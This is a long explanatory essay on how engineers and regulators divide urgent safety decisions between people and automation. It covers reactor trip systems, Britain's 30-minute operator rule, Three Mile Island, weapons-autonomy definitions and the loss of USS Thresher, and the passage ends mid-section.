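# Human control and decision time in military and civilian safety-critical automation

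## What human control means when time is short

Safety-critical automation is equipment that makes, or helps people make, decisions on which lives depend, such as whether to shut down a reactor, pull an aircraft out of a dive or fire on an incoming missile. Some of these decisions are needed faster than people can make them well. Engineers, regulators and armed forces have divided the work between people and machines in different ways, and nuclear technology includes examples of both extremes.

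A civil power reactor shuts down automatically, without human approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its review plan a trip system that automatically starts moving the control rods to stop the chain reaction before the fuel exceeds its design limits. General Design Criterion 20, as summarised by NRC (2013), requires this automatic start. By contrast, a US nuclear launch depends on a decision by one person, the president, who may have only minutes to make it.

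The harm a mistake could do helps explain why one decision went to a machine and the other to a human being. Urgency cannot explain it, because both decisions are urgent. An unneeded launch could start a nuclear war, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back, whereas an unneeded shutdown only loses some electricity.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot take a given action until that person selects or authorises it. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can select, authorise or stop that particular action.

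Much of the vocabulary of human control comes from debates about weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* defines "in the loop" with Pentagon wording from 2012, "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, uses different terms. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if it is also designed to let operators step in and end an engagement. Noah Tan's 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, roughly equates semi-autonomous with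 in the loop and operator-supervised with on the loop. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so the wording may change.

The match is only rough, because a person can be in the loop at one moment and out of it at the next. The directive counts a "fire and forget" homing missile as semi-autonomous as long as the operator chose the target, even if nobody can stop the missile after launch. The reactor's operators are likewise in the loop when they start it up and out of the loop when it trips automatically, though they can also trip it by hand. It makes more sense to apply these labels to single decisions than to whole systems.

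An observer also cannot tell from the hardware which label applies. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the US company Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop" because it can complete a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That procedure puts a person in the loop, but the drone's owner can change it much faster than the drone's design.

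### Authority, information, time and the power to stop

Most official statements about human control promise formal authority. All five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, but they have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for putting the principle into practice. Such a pledge establishes who decides, but not what that person will know, how long they will have, or whether they can halt a process that has already begun.

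A person can easily have authority, time, information or the means to intervene without having all four. A president has the authority to launch but perhaps not the time to think. An officer may have authority and an hour to decide, but see only a machine's recommendation and none of the sensor data behind it. A drone operator may see that the aircraft is heading for the wrong vehicle but have no working radio link to stop it. A technician standing next to the circuit breaker can stop a system, but only the shift supervisor may order it stopped.

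Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, requires more than the right to operate a system. People must also understand how the system reaches its decisions and have effective means of intervening. Liu and Xu cite earlier work that makes adequate time part of the concept.

The Pentagon directive requires several of these things. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give them feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon adds that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a time requirement, although it gives no number of seconds. Only testing can show whether a real crew can meet it with a real weapon.

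### The time test

A system's designers can rely on a person for an action only if

time required + margin < time available.

*Time available* is the interval between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which action still works. It usually depends on physical limits, such as how fast a fire spreads or a missile travels. In war an opponent may also try to shorten it, which is part of the thinking behind the military "decision cycle". *Time required* is how long a person needs to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide, and carry out the action. The margin allows for uncertainty in both figures.

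NUREG-1852, a 2007 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the most careful public account of how to fill in these terms. It sets out how a nuclear plant can show that its staff will manage the manual actions they have to perform outside the main control room after a fire. Its scope is narrow, but the reasoning also applies to most of the decisions in aircraft and weapons.

Time required includes much more than turning a valve. Control-room staff have to notice the cue, confirm where the fire is, find the right plan and procedures, call out the fire brigade, and reach the colleague who will do the job. That colleague collects tools, a radio and perhaps protective clothing, walks to the place, does the work (sometimes only after someone else finishes an earlier step), checks that the plant has responded, and reports back. The NRC wants the plant to time all of this in a demonstration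 with a randomly chosen established crew.

The NRC calls an action *feasible* if the demonstration fits into the time available. It calls an action *reliable* only if different crews can repeat it within that time, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. One successful demonstration does not establish reliability. In a real fire, a door may be locked, a handwheel may be stiff, and there may be smoke, water on the floor, and charged hoses across the corridor. Some people work badly in a breathing mask, some crews are slower, and anyone may make a slip and need time to recover from it. The time available is also uncertain, since a fast fire can disable equipment long before a smouldering one would.

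While drafting a rule that it later abandoned, the NRC concluded that a factor of two would reasonably cover these uncertainties. If the demonstration took 12 minutes, for example, the crew should have 24. The 2007 guide presents this factor as an illustration of the reasoning and states that it is not a standard for every case.

A more exact method treats both times as probability distributions and estimates the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe how they gathered expert advice for the NRC on estimating the two distributions. In an invented example, the time required averages 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, the time available averages 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, and the two are independent and normally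 distributed. The crew has 8 minutes to spare on average. But the difference between the two times has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the square root of 3² + 4², so the crew will be too late about 5.5% of the time. Raising the average time available to 24 minutes lowers that probability to less than 1%.

If an action fails the test, the plant can store the tools where the work will happen or send two people instead of one. If that does not help, it has to install fire barriers and automatic suppression instead of relying on people. Regulators have also used time to decide what to automate from the start. NRC's *Item B-17*, an issue identified in 1978, sought a time criterion for operators' safety actions that would also determine whether a plant needed automatic actuation. *Early initiation of safety systems*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, now advises against designs that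 depend on operators within roughly the first 30 minutes.

Having enough time does not guarantee a good decision. A crew with an hour to act can still do the wrong thing if a gauge is misleading. According to an NRC description, the agency's current method for estimating human error combines the chance of running out of time with the effects of poor information, complexity, interruption, fatigue and stress.

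### When to act on a warning

Human control when time is short depends largely on whether the system has a *safe state*, a condition that people or machines can put it into when in doubt, with tolerable consequences. A reactor's safe state is hot shutdown, which the NRC's fire guide aims to protect. In hot shutdown the chain reaction has stopped, but the plant must keep removing the heat that the fuel still gives off. An airliner at cruising altitude has no comparable state, and a warship under missile attack does not become safe by holding its fire.

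Anyone who must decide whether to act on an uncertain warning can make two kinds of error. Here, a *false alarm* means acting when there was no danger, and a *miss* means failing to act when there was. With the same sensors, making one rarer generally makes the other more common, so somebody has to choose a balance. A short calculation shows where that balance lies.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the warning and whatever else the decision-maker knows. Let C_false be the extra cost of acting when there is no danger, compared with doing nothing. Let C_miss be the extra harm from doing nothing when the danger is real, compared with acting. Acting is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding back is a mistake only if there is danger, and its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when p × C_miss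 is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is one half. Only the ratio of the costs matters.

Now take a reactor, with costs invented for the purpose. A needless trip costs $2 million in lost electricity and wear. Failing to trip when the core is overheating costs $10 billion. The threshold is 2 / 10,002, or about 0.02%, so the reactor should trip whenever the chance of real danger is above roughly 1 in 5,000. Suppose further that real overheating occurs once in a million hours of operation, that the sensor always catches it, and that the sensor also gives a false warning once in every thousand hours. Only about one warning in a thousand is then genuine. The reactor should still trip on every one of them: over a million hours the thousand needless trips cost $2 billion and prevent a $10 billion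 accident. (The owner, facing nearly nine needless trips a year, would be well advised to buy a better sensor.)

If acting wrongly would instead do nine times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 90%. For a nuclear launch on warning of attack, C_miss measures only the difference an immediate launch would have made, such as saving missiles from destruction in their silos. It does not include all the harm from the attack, because launching does not stop warheads already in flight. A needless launch could do as much harm as any decision a person can make.

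The rule takes p as given, but nobody has the records to estimate it for events that have hardly ever happened. In war, the other side also tries to corrupt the estimate; the Pentagon directive lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure. The rule also omits a third option that is often available, which is to look again. If the harm does not grow in the meantime, a decision-maker loses nothing by waiting until the time left equals the time required plus the margin. Where a safe state can be reached with little loss, as in a reactor, there is little reason to wait.

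The harms from false alarms and misses are hard to compare. They may fall on different people, there is no agreed way to weigh deaths against dollars, and the hundredth false alarm does not have the same effect as the first if the crew has stopped listening. The law of war also forbids some attacks regardless of how the harms compare. Still, people who never write down a threshold are choosing one in practice. The Pentagon directive says that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It therefore accepts some false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but gives no numbers.

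### Trusting the machine the right amount

When a machine gives the warning and a person decides, the result also depends on how far the person trusts the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) lists it among the core problems of generative AI, but it also occurs with much simpler equipment. The opposite error is to ignore a reliable system. Operators of the invented reactor sensor would very likely make a similar mistake and start to dismiss its warnings after hundreds of false ones in a row, although acting on each one was still the right policy. *Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. It is difficult to achieve because a system with an excellent record in ordinary conditions may perform poorly in the rare ones where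 the decision matters most. Checking the output helps but takes time, and a person who has no time to check can only accept the machine's answer or reject it on instinct.

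## Civil nuclear power plants and the 30-minute rule

Designers of nuclear power plants try to have automatic equipment handle the first minutes of an accident, so that safety depends on the operators only after they have had time to work out what is wrong. The half hour that British and other European regulators allow for this is a design rule, not a measurement of how quickly people think.

### From sensor to scram

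A reactor protection system rapidly shuts down ("scrams" or "trips") the reactor when the plant leaves its safe operating limits, and starts the emergency cooling if there is an accident. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, traces the signals through a common design of pressurized-water reactor. In this type of reactor, a tank of water and steam called the pressurizer helps keep the cooling water at such high pressure that it cannot boil. Four instruments measure the pressure in the tank, and each feeds an electronic switch that turns off if the reading reaches 2,385 pounds per square inch.

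The reactor keeps running if one switch turns off, but if two turn off, a logic circuit cuts the current to the coils that hold the reactor trip breakers closed. The breakers open, the control-rod drives lose power, and the rods fall into the core. According to the association of Western European nuclear regulators (WENRA, 2021), a scram system should stop the chain reaction in 4 to 6 seconds.

Requiring two votes out of four makes both false alarms and misses rarer than with a single sensor. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real rise in pressure and a 1% chance on any given day of falsely reporting one. A reactor with one sensor would have those same error rates. If any one of four sensors could trip the reactor, it would almost never miss a real rise, but it would trip needlessly on about 4% of days. With two votes out of four, it would miss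 about 4 real rises in a million and trip needlessly on about 0.06% of days.

*Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes another voting scheme, called "one out of two taken twice". Four water-level switches form two pairs, and the reactor trips when at least one switch in each pair responds. With the same invented figures, this scheme gives slightly fewer needless trips than two out of four, but about fifty times as many misses.

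This arithmetic assumes that the sensors fail independently, but a single fire could burn through all their cables. The Westinghouse design therefore gives each of the four channels its own power supply and its own cable route through the building. It also monitors several different quantities, so other sensors will generally detect a fault that the pressure sensors miss. The signals go to two separate sets of logic circuits, each with its own breaker, and opening either breaker drops all the rods.

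The most likely failure of the system is a loss of electrical power, and that too drops the rods. Engineers can build in this kind of safety only where shutting down is safe. A submarine, for example, may need its reactor's power to surface. In a power station the arrangement works very well. The NRC attributes only 6.3% of the estimated risk of core damage at the Surry plant in Virginia to failures of the protection system, and 1.3% at Sequoyah in Tennessee. If the system did not work at all, the risk would be about 1,300 times as high at Surry and 450 times as high at Sequoyah.

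### Starting the emergency cooling

The fuel still gives off heat after a scram, and if a pipe breaks, the reactor may also be losing the water that carries this heat away. Falling pressure in the pressurizer is one sign of this water loss. When two of three pressure channels read below 1,807 pounds per square inch, the protection system starts *safety injection*, which another chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes.

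This one signal trips the reactor if it is still running. It also starts pumps that force water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the cooling system. It closes most of the pipes that pass through the containment building and brings in a backup water supply for the steam generators. The emergency diesel generators start even if the grid is still supplying power, and the control room switches to filtered air. A crew doing all this by hand would have to complete a long list of steps correctly and in order, just when they were least sure what had happened.

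For the first 45 to 60 seconds, operators cannot interrupt the safety injection sequence. The designers added this lock to protect a valid start and to avoid leaving valves and pumps in the wrong positions by stopping halfway. After that, an operator can press a reset button to remove the start signal, but the pumps keep running until someone turns them off. The reset also blocks any further automatic start until an operator starts the injection by hand or closes the trip breakers again. Operators can start safety injection by hand at any time, from either of two places on the control board.

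In this American design, then, the crew can start emergency cooling whenever they like and can stop it after about a minute.

### Britain's half hour

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a much longer period in its November 2024 guidance for inspectors on judging a *safety case*, the documented argument that a plant is safe. A fault is "fast-acting" if it typically needs a response in less than 30 minutes. For such faults, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically and to be large enough to work for about 30 minutes without help. For example, a plant might need a bigger tank of cooling water so that nobody has to switch to another source early on.

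ONR's reason is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something has gone wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The rule gives them fewer chances to make things worse by leaving them nothing essential to do in that period.

Operators may still act during the first 30 minutes. They may start a safety system before the automatic equipment does, try to restore one that fails to start or does not work properly, or act early for commercial reasons. But during that time they should not be able to turn off or turn down a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it.

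The principle behind this is that operators must not be able to "negate a correct safety system action". In practice, "correct" means that the system is doing what the sensor readings currently require. If the sensors are wrong, the lock prevents operators from correcting the mistake. ONR accepts that risk only for unneeded starts, which makes sense where they do little harm and an unwarranted stop may melt the core. Even unneeded starts carry some risk, because too much cold water at high pressure can also do harm.

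### The timeline

ONR lists seven points in time that a safety case should consider. The right-hand column of the table gives invented values for a fault in which operators must start a pump.

| Point | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Conditions in the plant call for a safety system | minute 0 |
| T1 | The control room receives an indication of this | minute 0 |
| Tp | By estimate, the crew have diagnosed the problem and are ready to act | minute 25 |
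| T2 | The safety case may begin to count manual actions | minute 30 |
| Tc | By estimate, the crew have finished the action | minute 31 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the safety system can start and still succeed | minute 28 |
| T4 | The plant is in a safe, stable state | minute 40 |

T2 comes 30 minutes after T1, or at Tp if the crew need longer than 30 minutes to get ready. Tc is T2 plus the time needed to carry out the action, which is one minute here. The case succeeds only if Tc comes before T3.

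In the example, the crew would probably start the pump in time. They are ready at minute 25, the pump could be running at minute 26, and the deadline is minute 28. But the safety case cannot count anything they do before minute 30, so it has them finishing at minute 31, three minutes too late. The designers of a new plant have to make the pump start automatically or change the plant so that the deadline comes later. With a deadline of minute 35, the manual action would pass with four minutes to spare.

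Automating an action may be worthwhile even if people could probably do it in time, because the chance of failure may still be large. If the crew's time is normally distributed around the estimate of 26 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the crew will miss the deadline almost one time in three, a failure rate no regulator would accept from a pump.

A stronger complaint is that the result under the rule is the same for a crew that could reliably start the pump within five minutes. T2 stays at minute 30 in ONR's timeline however fast the crew is. For the probabilistic analysis, which estimates how likely accidents are overall, ONR asks for realistic times and does not require the 30 minutes, so the same action can count for a great deal there and for nothing in another part of the safety case.

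### A principle with exceptions

ONR says the 30-minute figure is "not based on a systematic analysis" of how long operators need. Any such analysis would give a different answer for each event and each plant. The figure is a design principle meant to make engineers install large enough automatic systems. Operators may need much less time, or they may need more, in which case Tp replaces the 30 minutes.

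The exceptions to the 30-minute rule follow from this reasoning. A crane driver who sees a load begin to slip is already paying attention, faces few possible faults and can respond to all of them by stopping the crane. ONR therefore sees no need to allow the driver 30 minutes to think. Workers at a nuclear chemical plant may also be able to rely on evacuating in less than 30 minutes. Owners of simpler facilities can argue that the rule has little value for them, but it is up to them to make that case.

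Older plants may not meet the rule. In those cases, ONR judges each early manual action separately, and the owner must explain why automation is not reasonably practicable. The alarm must be unmistakable, the action must be simple, and operators must have clear feedback and regular training. There must also be enough spare time to allow for other tasks and for errors in the time estimate.

The rule also does not apply to severe accidents, which go beyond what the designers planned for. Operators may have to act early because no other option remains. ONR tells inspectors to treat claims about such actions with considerable caution, since staff will have met these conditions only in exercises and limited simulations.

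### Thirty minutes from what?

The European and international rules look similar, but they differ on when the 30 minutes begin. In January 2008, a reviewer of an American draft on manual actions raised the same issue in a margin comment, since published by the NRC: "Less than 30 minutes from what?"

WENRA counts the 30 minutes from the initiating event, such as a pipe break. ONR counts them from when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. The two moments often coincide, but suppose a slow leak takes 10 minutes to set off an alarm. Under WENRA's rule, the safety case can rely on operators from minute 30, when they have known about the leak for 20 minutes. Under ONR's rule, it can rely on them only from minute 40. ONR's rule is more cautious here, and it makes more sense if the purpose is to give people time to think, because operators can't start diagnosing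 a leak until they know about it.

WENRA's rule covers only reactors, whereas ONR's also covers other nuclear facilities. WENRA also allows earlier actions if clear written procedures and regular practice on a full-scale simulator justify them. Its wording on cancelling an automatic action is softer than ONR's. The design should "minimize the likelihood" that operators defeat the protection system, and must not stop them from taking correct action in an accident.

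The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes only as an example. Under its guide to safety analysis, analysts should assume that operators do nothing until "a conservatively specified time" has passed, which might be 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. The analysts have to justify the figure for each reactor design. A separate IAEA design standard, which ONR quotes, calls for a long enough interval between detection and action, so the time is counted from detection.

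ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure for work outside the control room. It allows at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, then adds the time for each further step. If calling a technician takes 2 minutes, the walk takes 10 and operating the valve takes 5, the total is 47 minutes. A longer walk in protective clothing could bring the total to more than 60. ONR warns that an hour may not be enough even on realistic assumptions.

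The American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, uses time to decide which safety actions people may perform, but American practice does not rely on a single number. The first edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), required designers to automate any action that failed the time tests or change the system. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), calculates one interval for diagnosis and another for the operator's action. Like ONR's half hour, these intervals are minimums for designers. ANS states that they are not a basis for the actual times in procedures or training.

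Owners of American plants may also propose their own times if they have analysed human performance. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a flawed analysis at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. Operators there had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to another water supply before a tank ran low, which took more than ten manual actions after the low-level alarm. After a small pipe break, a new procedure left them 11.3 minutes. The owner had tested crews on a simulator, but it could not reproduce the failure of one important valve, so the tests left out the extra steps that this failure would require. The NRC found that the owner had not justified the change.

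At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the owner found that an emergency water intake could not supply enough water after an earthquake when the river was low. It relied on operators to shut off less important uses of the water. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would survive one for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action.

Both cases support a fixed rule. An owner who can save money by relying on people has an incentive to conclude that they will act fast enough or that the water will last. A fixed 30-minute limit leaves less room for such optimistic estimates. Its drawback is that it requires some unnecessary automation, which can also fail.

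However much time is available, the American standard also allows an operator to perform a safety action only if a single mistake in one manipulation will not take the plant beyond its design requirements.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the automatic systems at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, worked more or less as designed. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor scrammed within seconds, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let off pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes into the accident, pressure in the reactor's cooling system dropped sharply and two large pumps began to inject water automatically.

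The operators cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. For long periods that day the plant had too little injection or none. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

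The crew acted on the water level in the pressurizer. Operators learned to judge the amount of water in the reactor by this level and took a high reading to mean there was enough, as Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explained. On that day the level was high and rising, and the crew worried that the system was "going solid", which means filling completely with water and losing the cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure.

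The water level in the pressurizer reliably indicated how much water was in the reactor only while the water in the rest of the system stayed liquid. When the top of the pressurizer leaked, the pressure fell, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water.

*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the Atomic Insights blog, argues that the operators' training led them to turn off the injection when the pressurizer level rose. The record supports much of this. According to BTW Media, the crew had done better than the national average in the licensing process, but the commission found that training, examinations and procedures had not prepared them for such an event. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in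 Ohio. The pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose, and the operators interrupted the injection, though that plant escaped core damage. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake, it is hard to blame the individuals. Three Mile Island's managers and engineers, who were not at the controls, also had difficulty making sense of events.

The control room's design made the mistake more likely and harder to discover. A light on the panel went out when the control system signaled the relief valve to close, whether or not the valve had moved. No instrument directly measured the water level around the core. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) add in *Bring Buttons Back* that the warning lights and alarms were disorienting and that a single-line printer delivered status reports too slowly to be useful.

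Goedicke and colleagues blame a design philosophy that "sidelined human control", and they want more physical switches in automated systems. The accident is an odd example for that argument, because the control room was full of physical switches and the crew had enough control to overrule an automatic system that was responding correctly. The crew lacked information, and a switch or a screen would have helped if it had shown the actual position of the valve.

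The British rule would have partly helped. In a plant that followed ONR's guidance, the crew could not have cut the injection during the first 30 minutes while a protection signal for it was still active, so water would have kept flowing to the core at the start. But more than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and a crew who still trusted the pressurizer level could have turned the injection down as soon as the half hour was over. Extra time helps mainly when operators receive new evidence or begin to doubt the evidence they have. ONR's guidance addresses this separately. Where a plant relies on operators to support a safety system early on, they must have a direct way to see whether the system has received a demand and whether it has worked.

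### The American decision against a time rule

Issue B-17, the NRC's own attempt at a time criterion, was already open when the accident happened. It could have led plants to automate many of the safety actions that operators then carried out by hand. In March 1982 the staff estimated what this would achieve. NRC lists the failure rates they assumed:

| Who or what performs the action | Assumed failures |
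|---|---|
| Automatic controls | about 1 in 10,000 demands |
| Trained operators, early and under high stress | about 1 in 100 demands |
| Trained operators, later on | about 1 in 1,000 demands |

If these figures are right, a machine is a hundred times as reliable as a person at the start of an accident and ten times as reliable later. The figures were order-of-magnitude assumptions that nobody had measured for this purpose, although researchers have since timed crews in simulators. They agree with ONR's premise that people make fewer errors once the first shock is over.

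The staff also assumed that operator error accounted for 40% of the total risk from the plants. New criteria would automate half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones. The estimated benefit was a reduction of 7,800 man-rem (the combined radiation dose of everyone exposed) over the remaining life of all the plants. That is about 50 man-rem per reactor, or roughly one core melt avoided in 2.6 million years of reactor operation. The cost would be $72 million, mostly for equipment, or about $9,000 per man-rem.

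The estimated benefit looks too low even on the staff's own assumptions. They attributed half of the operators' share of the risk to the early period. Automating half of the operators' early actions should remove about half of that early risk, but the published figure corresponds to removing only 5% of it. The staff seem to have multiplied by the share of early actions that operators perform, 10%, although the risk from operators' errors already reflects how much they do. The estimate for the later period has a similar problem. Without this step, the benefit would be nearly five times as large. The staff warned that a more detailed analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction, and they gave the issue medium priority.

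The issue stayed open for another 18 years. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a 1991 conference paper from General Electric, reported that the NRC hoped to settle it with the revised ANS standard. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. Its staff concluded that other changes since 1978 had dealt with the problem. Plants had better training, simulators that matched their own control rooms, and a study of the accident risks at each site. They also had *symptom-based* emergency procedures, which tell operators how to respond to readings such as pressure and temperature, so they don't have to identify the accident first.

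Those changes address what went wrong at Three Mile Island better than B-17's original proposal to replace manual actions with automatic ones. Emergency injection there was already automatic, and the operators reduced it. A symptom-based procedure can require a crew to keep injecting water while pressure is low, whatever they believe the cause is.

Designers also cannot automate everything, because they cannot predict every fault. The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) recommended automating tasks that are rigidly prescribed, tedious or stressful, and keeping the operator as a "situation manager" for the unexpected. Designers of small reactors now want to fill this role with fewer people. The IAEA's experts also advised that automation should fail gradually, so that operators do not suddenly have to take over a job they have hardly ever practised.

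## Naval reactors and the loss of USS Thresher

When a power station trips its reactor, other stations on the grid supply its customers, but a submarine has no such backup. Its reactor powers the propeller and supplies most of the electricity, and a submerged boat that has become too heavy may have to drive itself upwards to survive. Shutting down the reactor may therefore endanger the crew, even though it leaves the reactor itself in a safe state.

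Hyman Rickover had run the US Navy's reactor programme for more than thirty years when he told a congressional subcommittee, eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, how naval reactors differ from civil ones (Rickover, 1979, *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*). A naval reactor, he said, has to change power much faster than a civil one and survive shocks far greater than the earthquakes that civil plants must withstand. The crew live close to it and must be able to repair it at sea. If an operator's mistake shuts it down while the ship is submerged near an enemy, the ship cannot just surface and start again.

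This changes the threshold for acting on a warning, which was about 1 in 5,000 for the hypothetical power reactor. At a submarine's maximum depth, a needless trip might kill everyone on board. If that is as bad as missing a real reactor accident, the threshold rises to one half. When the same submarine is tied up at a pier, the threshold is close to zero again, so a protection system with fixed settings cannot suit both situations.

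### Trained people and a simple reactor

Rickover wanted "minimum reliance" on automatic control, with operators running the plant directly, but the reactor itself had to handle expected changes in power without anyone taking immediate action. In a water-cooled reactor, for example, a rise in temperature makes the water less dense, which slows the chain reaction. Rickover relied on a stable reactor and wide safety margins to give operators time to think, whereas the British half-hour rule relies on machines to do this.

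Rickover's engineers designed for the worst credible conditions and preferred materials whose behaviour they already knew. They also included enough spare equipment that one failed component would neither damage the reactor nor shut it down. Avoiding a shutdown is less critical in the design of a power station.

Rickover considered the selection and training of operators at least as important as any other part of the programme. Every candidate for officer training came to Washington for interviews with several senior staff and then with Rickover. *Naval Reactors (NR)*, an account by Krahn, a former engineer on the headquarters staff, describes interviewers who might set a calculus problem and then ask about hobbies or world affairs. Many senior naval officers wanted to replace the interviews with academic requirements. Rickover refused, because a candidate with excellent grades might still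 be unable to take charge of a reactor at sea when things were going badly.

Operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. The first six months included about 700 hours in the classroom, and none of the examinations had multiple-choice questions. Students spent the next six months at one of eight working reactors on land, where they practised normal operation and emergencies. According to Krahn, officers had to learn every watch station, including those of the enlisted crew.

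Even under "direct operator control", Rickover required operators to follow detailed written procedures strictly, in emergencies as well as in normal running, rather than use their own judgement. An operator who follows such a procedure exactly is carrying out a decision that engineers made earlier, on land and with plenty of time. That is usually better than improvising under stress, but a strict procedure, like an automatic system, may not suit a situation that its designers did not foresee.

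The Navy protects information about its reactors, so it is hard to say exactly how much of a naval reactor is automatic. The inquiry into the loss of the submarine *Thresher* confirms that the reactor shut down automatically if its main coolant pumps stopped. In *US Navy reactors*, a pair of posts to an online forum, Spencer (1986) discusses a second-hand claim that the automatic systems could do nothing else without a person. The claim fits Rickover's testimony, but it is weak evidence.

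Rickover told Congress that the programme had never had a reactor accident in more than 1,800 reactor-years at sea. That record is impressive, but it is still consistent with a true rate as high as one accident in about 600 reactor-years (the upper 95% confidence limit). It also cannot show that manual control was the reason. Spencer doubts that manual control itself makes reactors safer, and suggests that the Navy's distrust of automation was accompanied by unusual care over materials, maintenance and training.

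Rickover's count of reactor accidents does not include *Thresher*, which sank with all 129 people on board. Searchers found no radioactivity above the normal background. The sinking was not a reactor accident by the programme's definition, although the loss of reactor power probably helped to sink the ship.

### Nine minutes on 10 April 1963

*Thresher* was the first of a new class of attack submarines. After nine months of repairs and modifications, it left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in New Hampshire on 9 April 1963, carrying 108 crew members and 21 other naval officers, shipyard employees and contractors. The next morning it began a dive to its *test depth*, the greatest depth at which it was supposed to operate. Published estimates put this at 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for earlier submarines.

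The rescue ship USS *Skylark* kept in touch with *Thresher* from the surface by underwater telephone, while Navy hydrophones about 30 nautical miles away picked up noise from the submarine. The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:47 | *Thresher* reports that it is starting the deep dive |
| about 9:09 | The submarine is at test depth |
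| 9:09:48 to 9:11:18 | Hydrophones pick up a noise, possibly air entering the ballast tanks |
| about 9:10 | *Thresher* reports a change of course and mentions no difficulty |
| 9:11 | The main coolant pumps stop running at fast speed |
| about 9:13 | *Thresher* reports "minor difficulties", an upward angle and an attempt to blow its tanks |
| 9:13:30 to 9:14:00 | Hydrophones pick up a second noise like that of a blow |
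| about 9:16 | *Skylark* hears a garbled message with the words "test depth" |
| about 9:17 | *Skylark* hears another, with the words "nine hundred north" |
| 9:18:06 | Hydrophones pick up a noise like that of an imploding hull |

According to the Naval Submarine League, many people think the garbled word before "test depth" was "exceeding" or "passing". The Day's *'Minor difficulties' enigma remains 55 years after Thresher tragedy* (2018) interprets the last message as reporting that the submarine was 900 feet below test depth, or about 2,200 feet down.

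The crew had about seven minutes between the change in the pumps and the collapse of the hull. The court observed that deeper diving had "compressed the time available" for dealing with a flood, and that this was not well recognised. In an early drill at the pier a few days before, the crew had taken 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak in one of the seawater systems. They would surely have improved with practice, but they needed to be about three times as fast. A volunteer team that sued the Navy for the records and has analysed them for the U.S. Naval Institute found that the chief engineer had asked for more engineering drills and been refused.

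### Steam and air

*Thresher* could rise quickly from test depth either by driving itself upwards with its main engines or by blowing water out of its ballast tanks with compressed air.

The engine trouble probably began with the coolant pumps. At fast speed, the pumps needed so much electricity that only the ship's steam-driven generators could supply it. If those generators stopped, the pumps stopped too, and the reactor scrammed. At slow speed, the pumps could have kept running on the battery. The Navy had chosen to run them at fast speed at a meeting in April 1961, hours before the ship's first trials, so that full power would be available at once in an emergency. Rickover attended and agreed. The volunteer team concludes that the faster pump speed helped little. The submarine force learned only after the ship sank that slow speed was more reliable.

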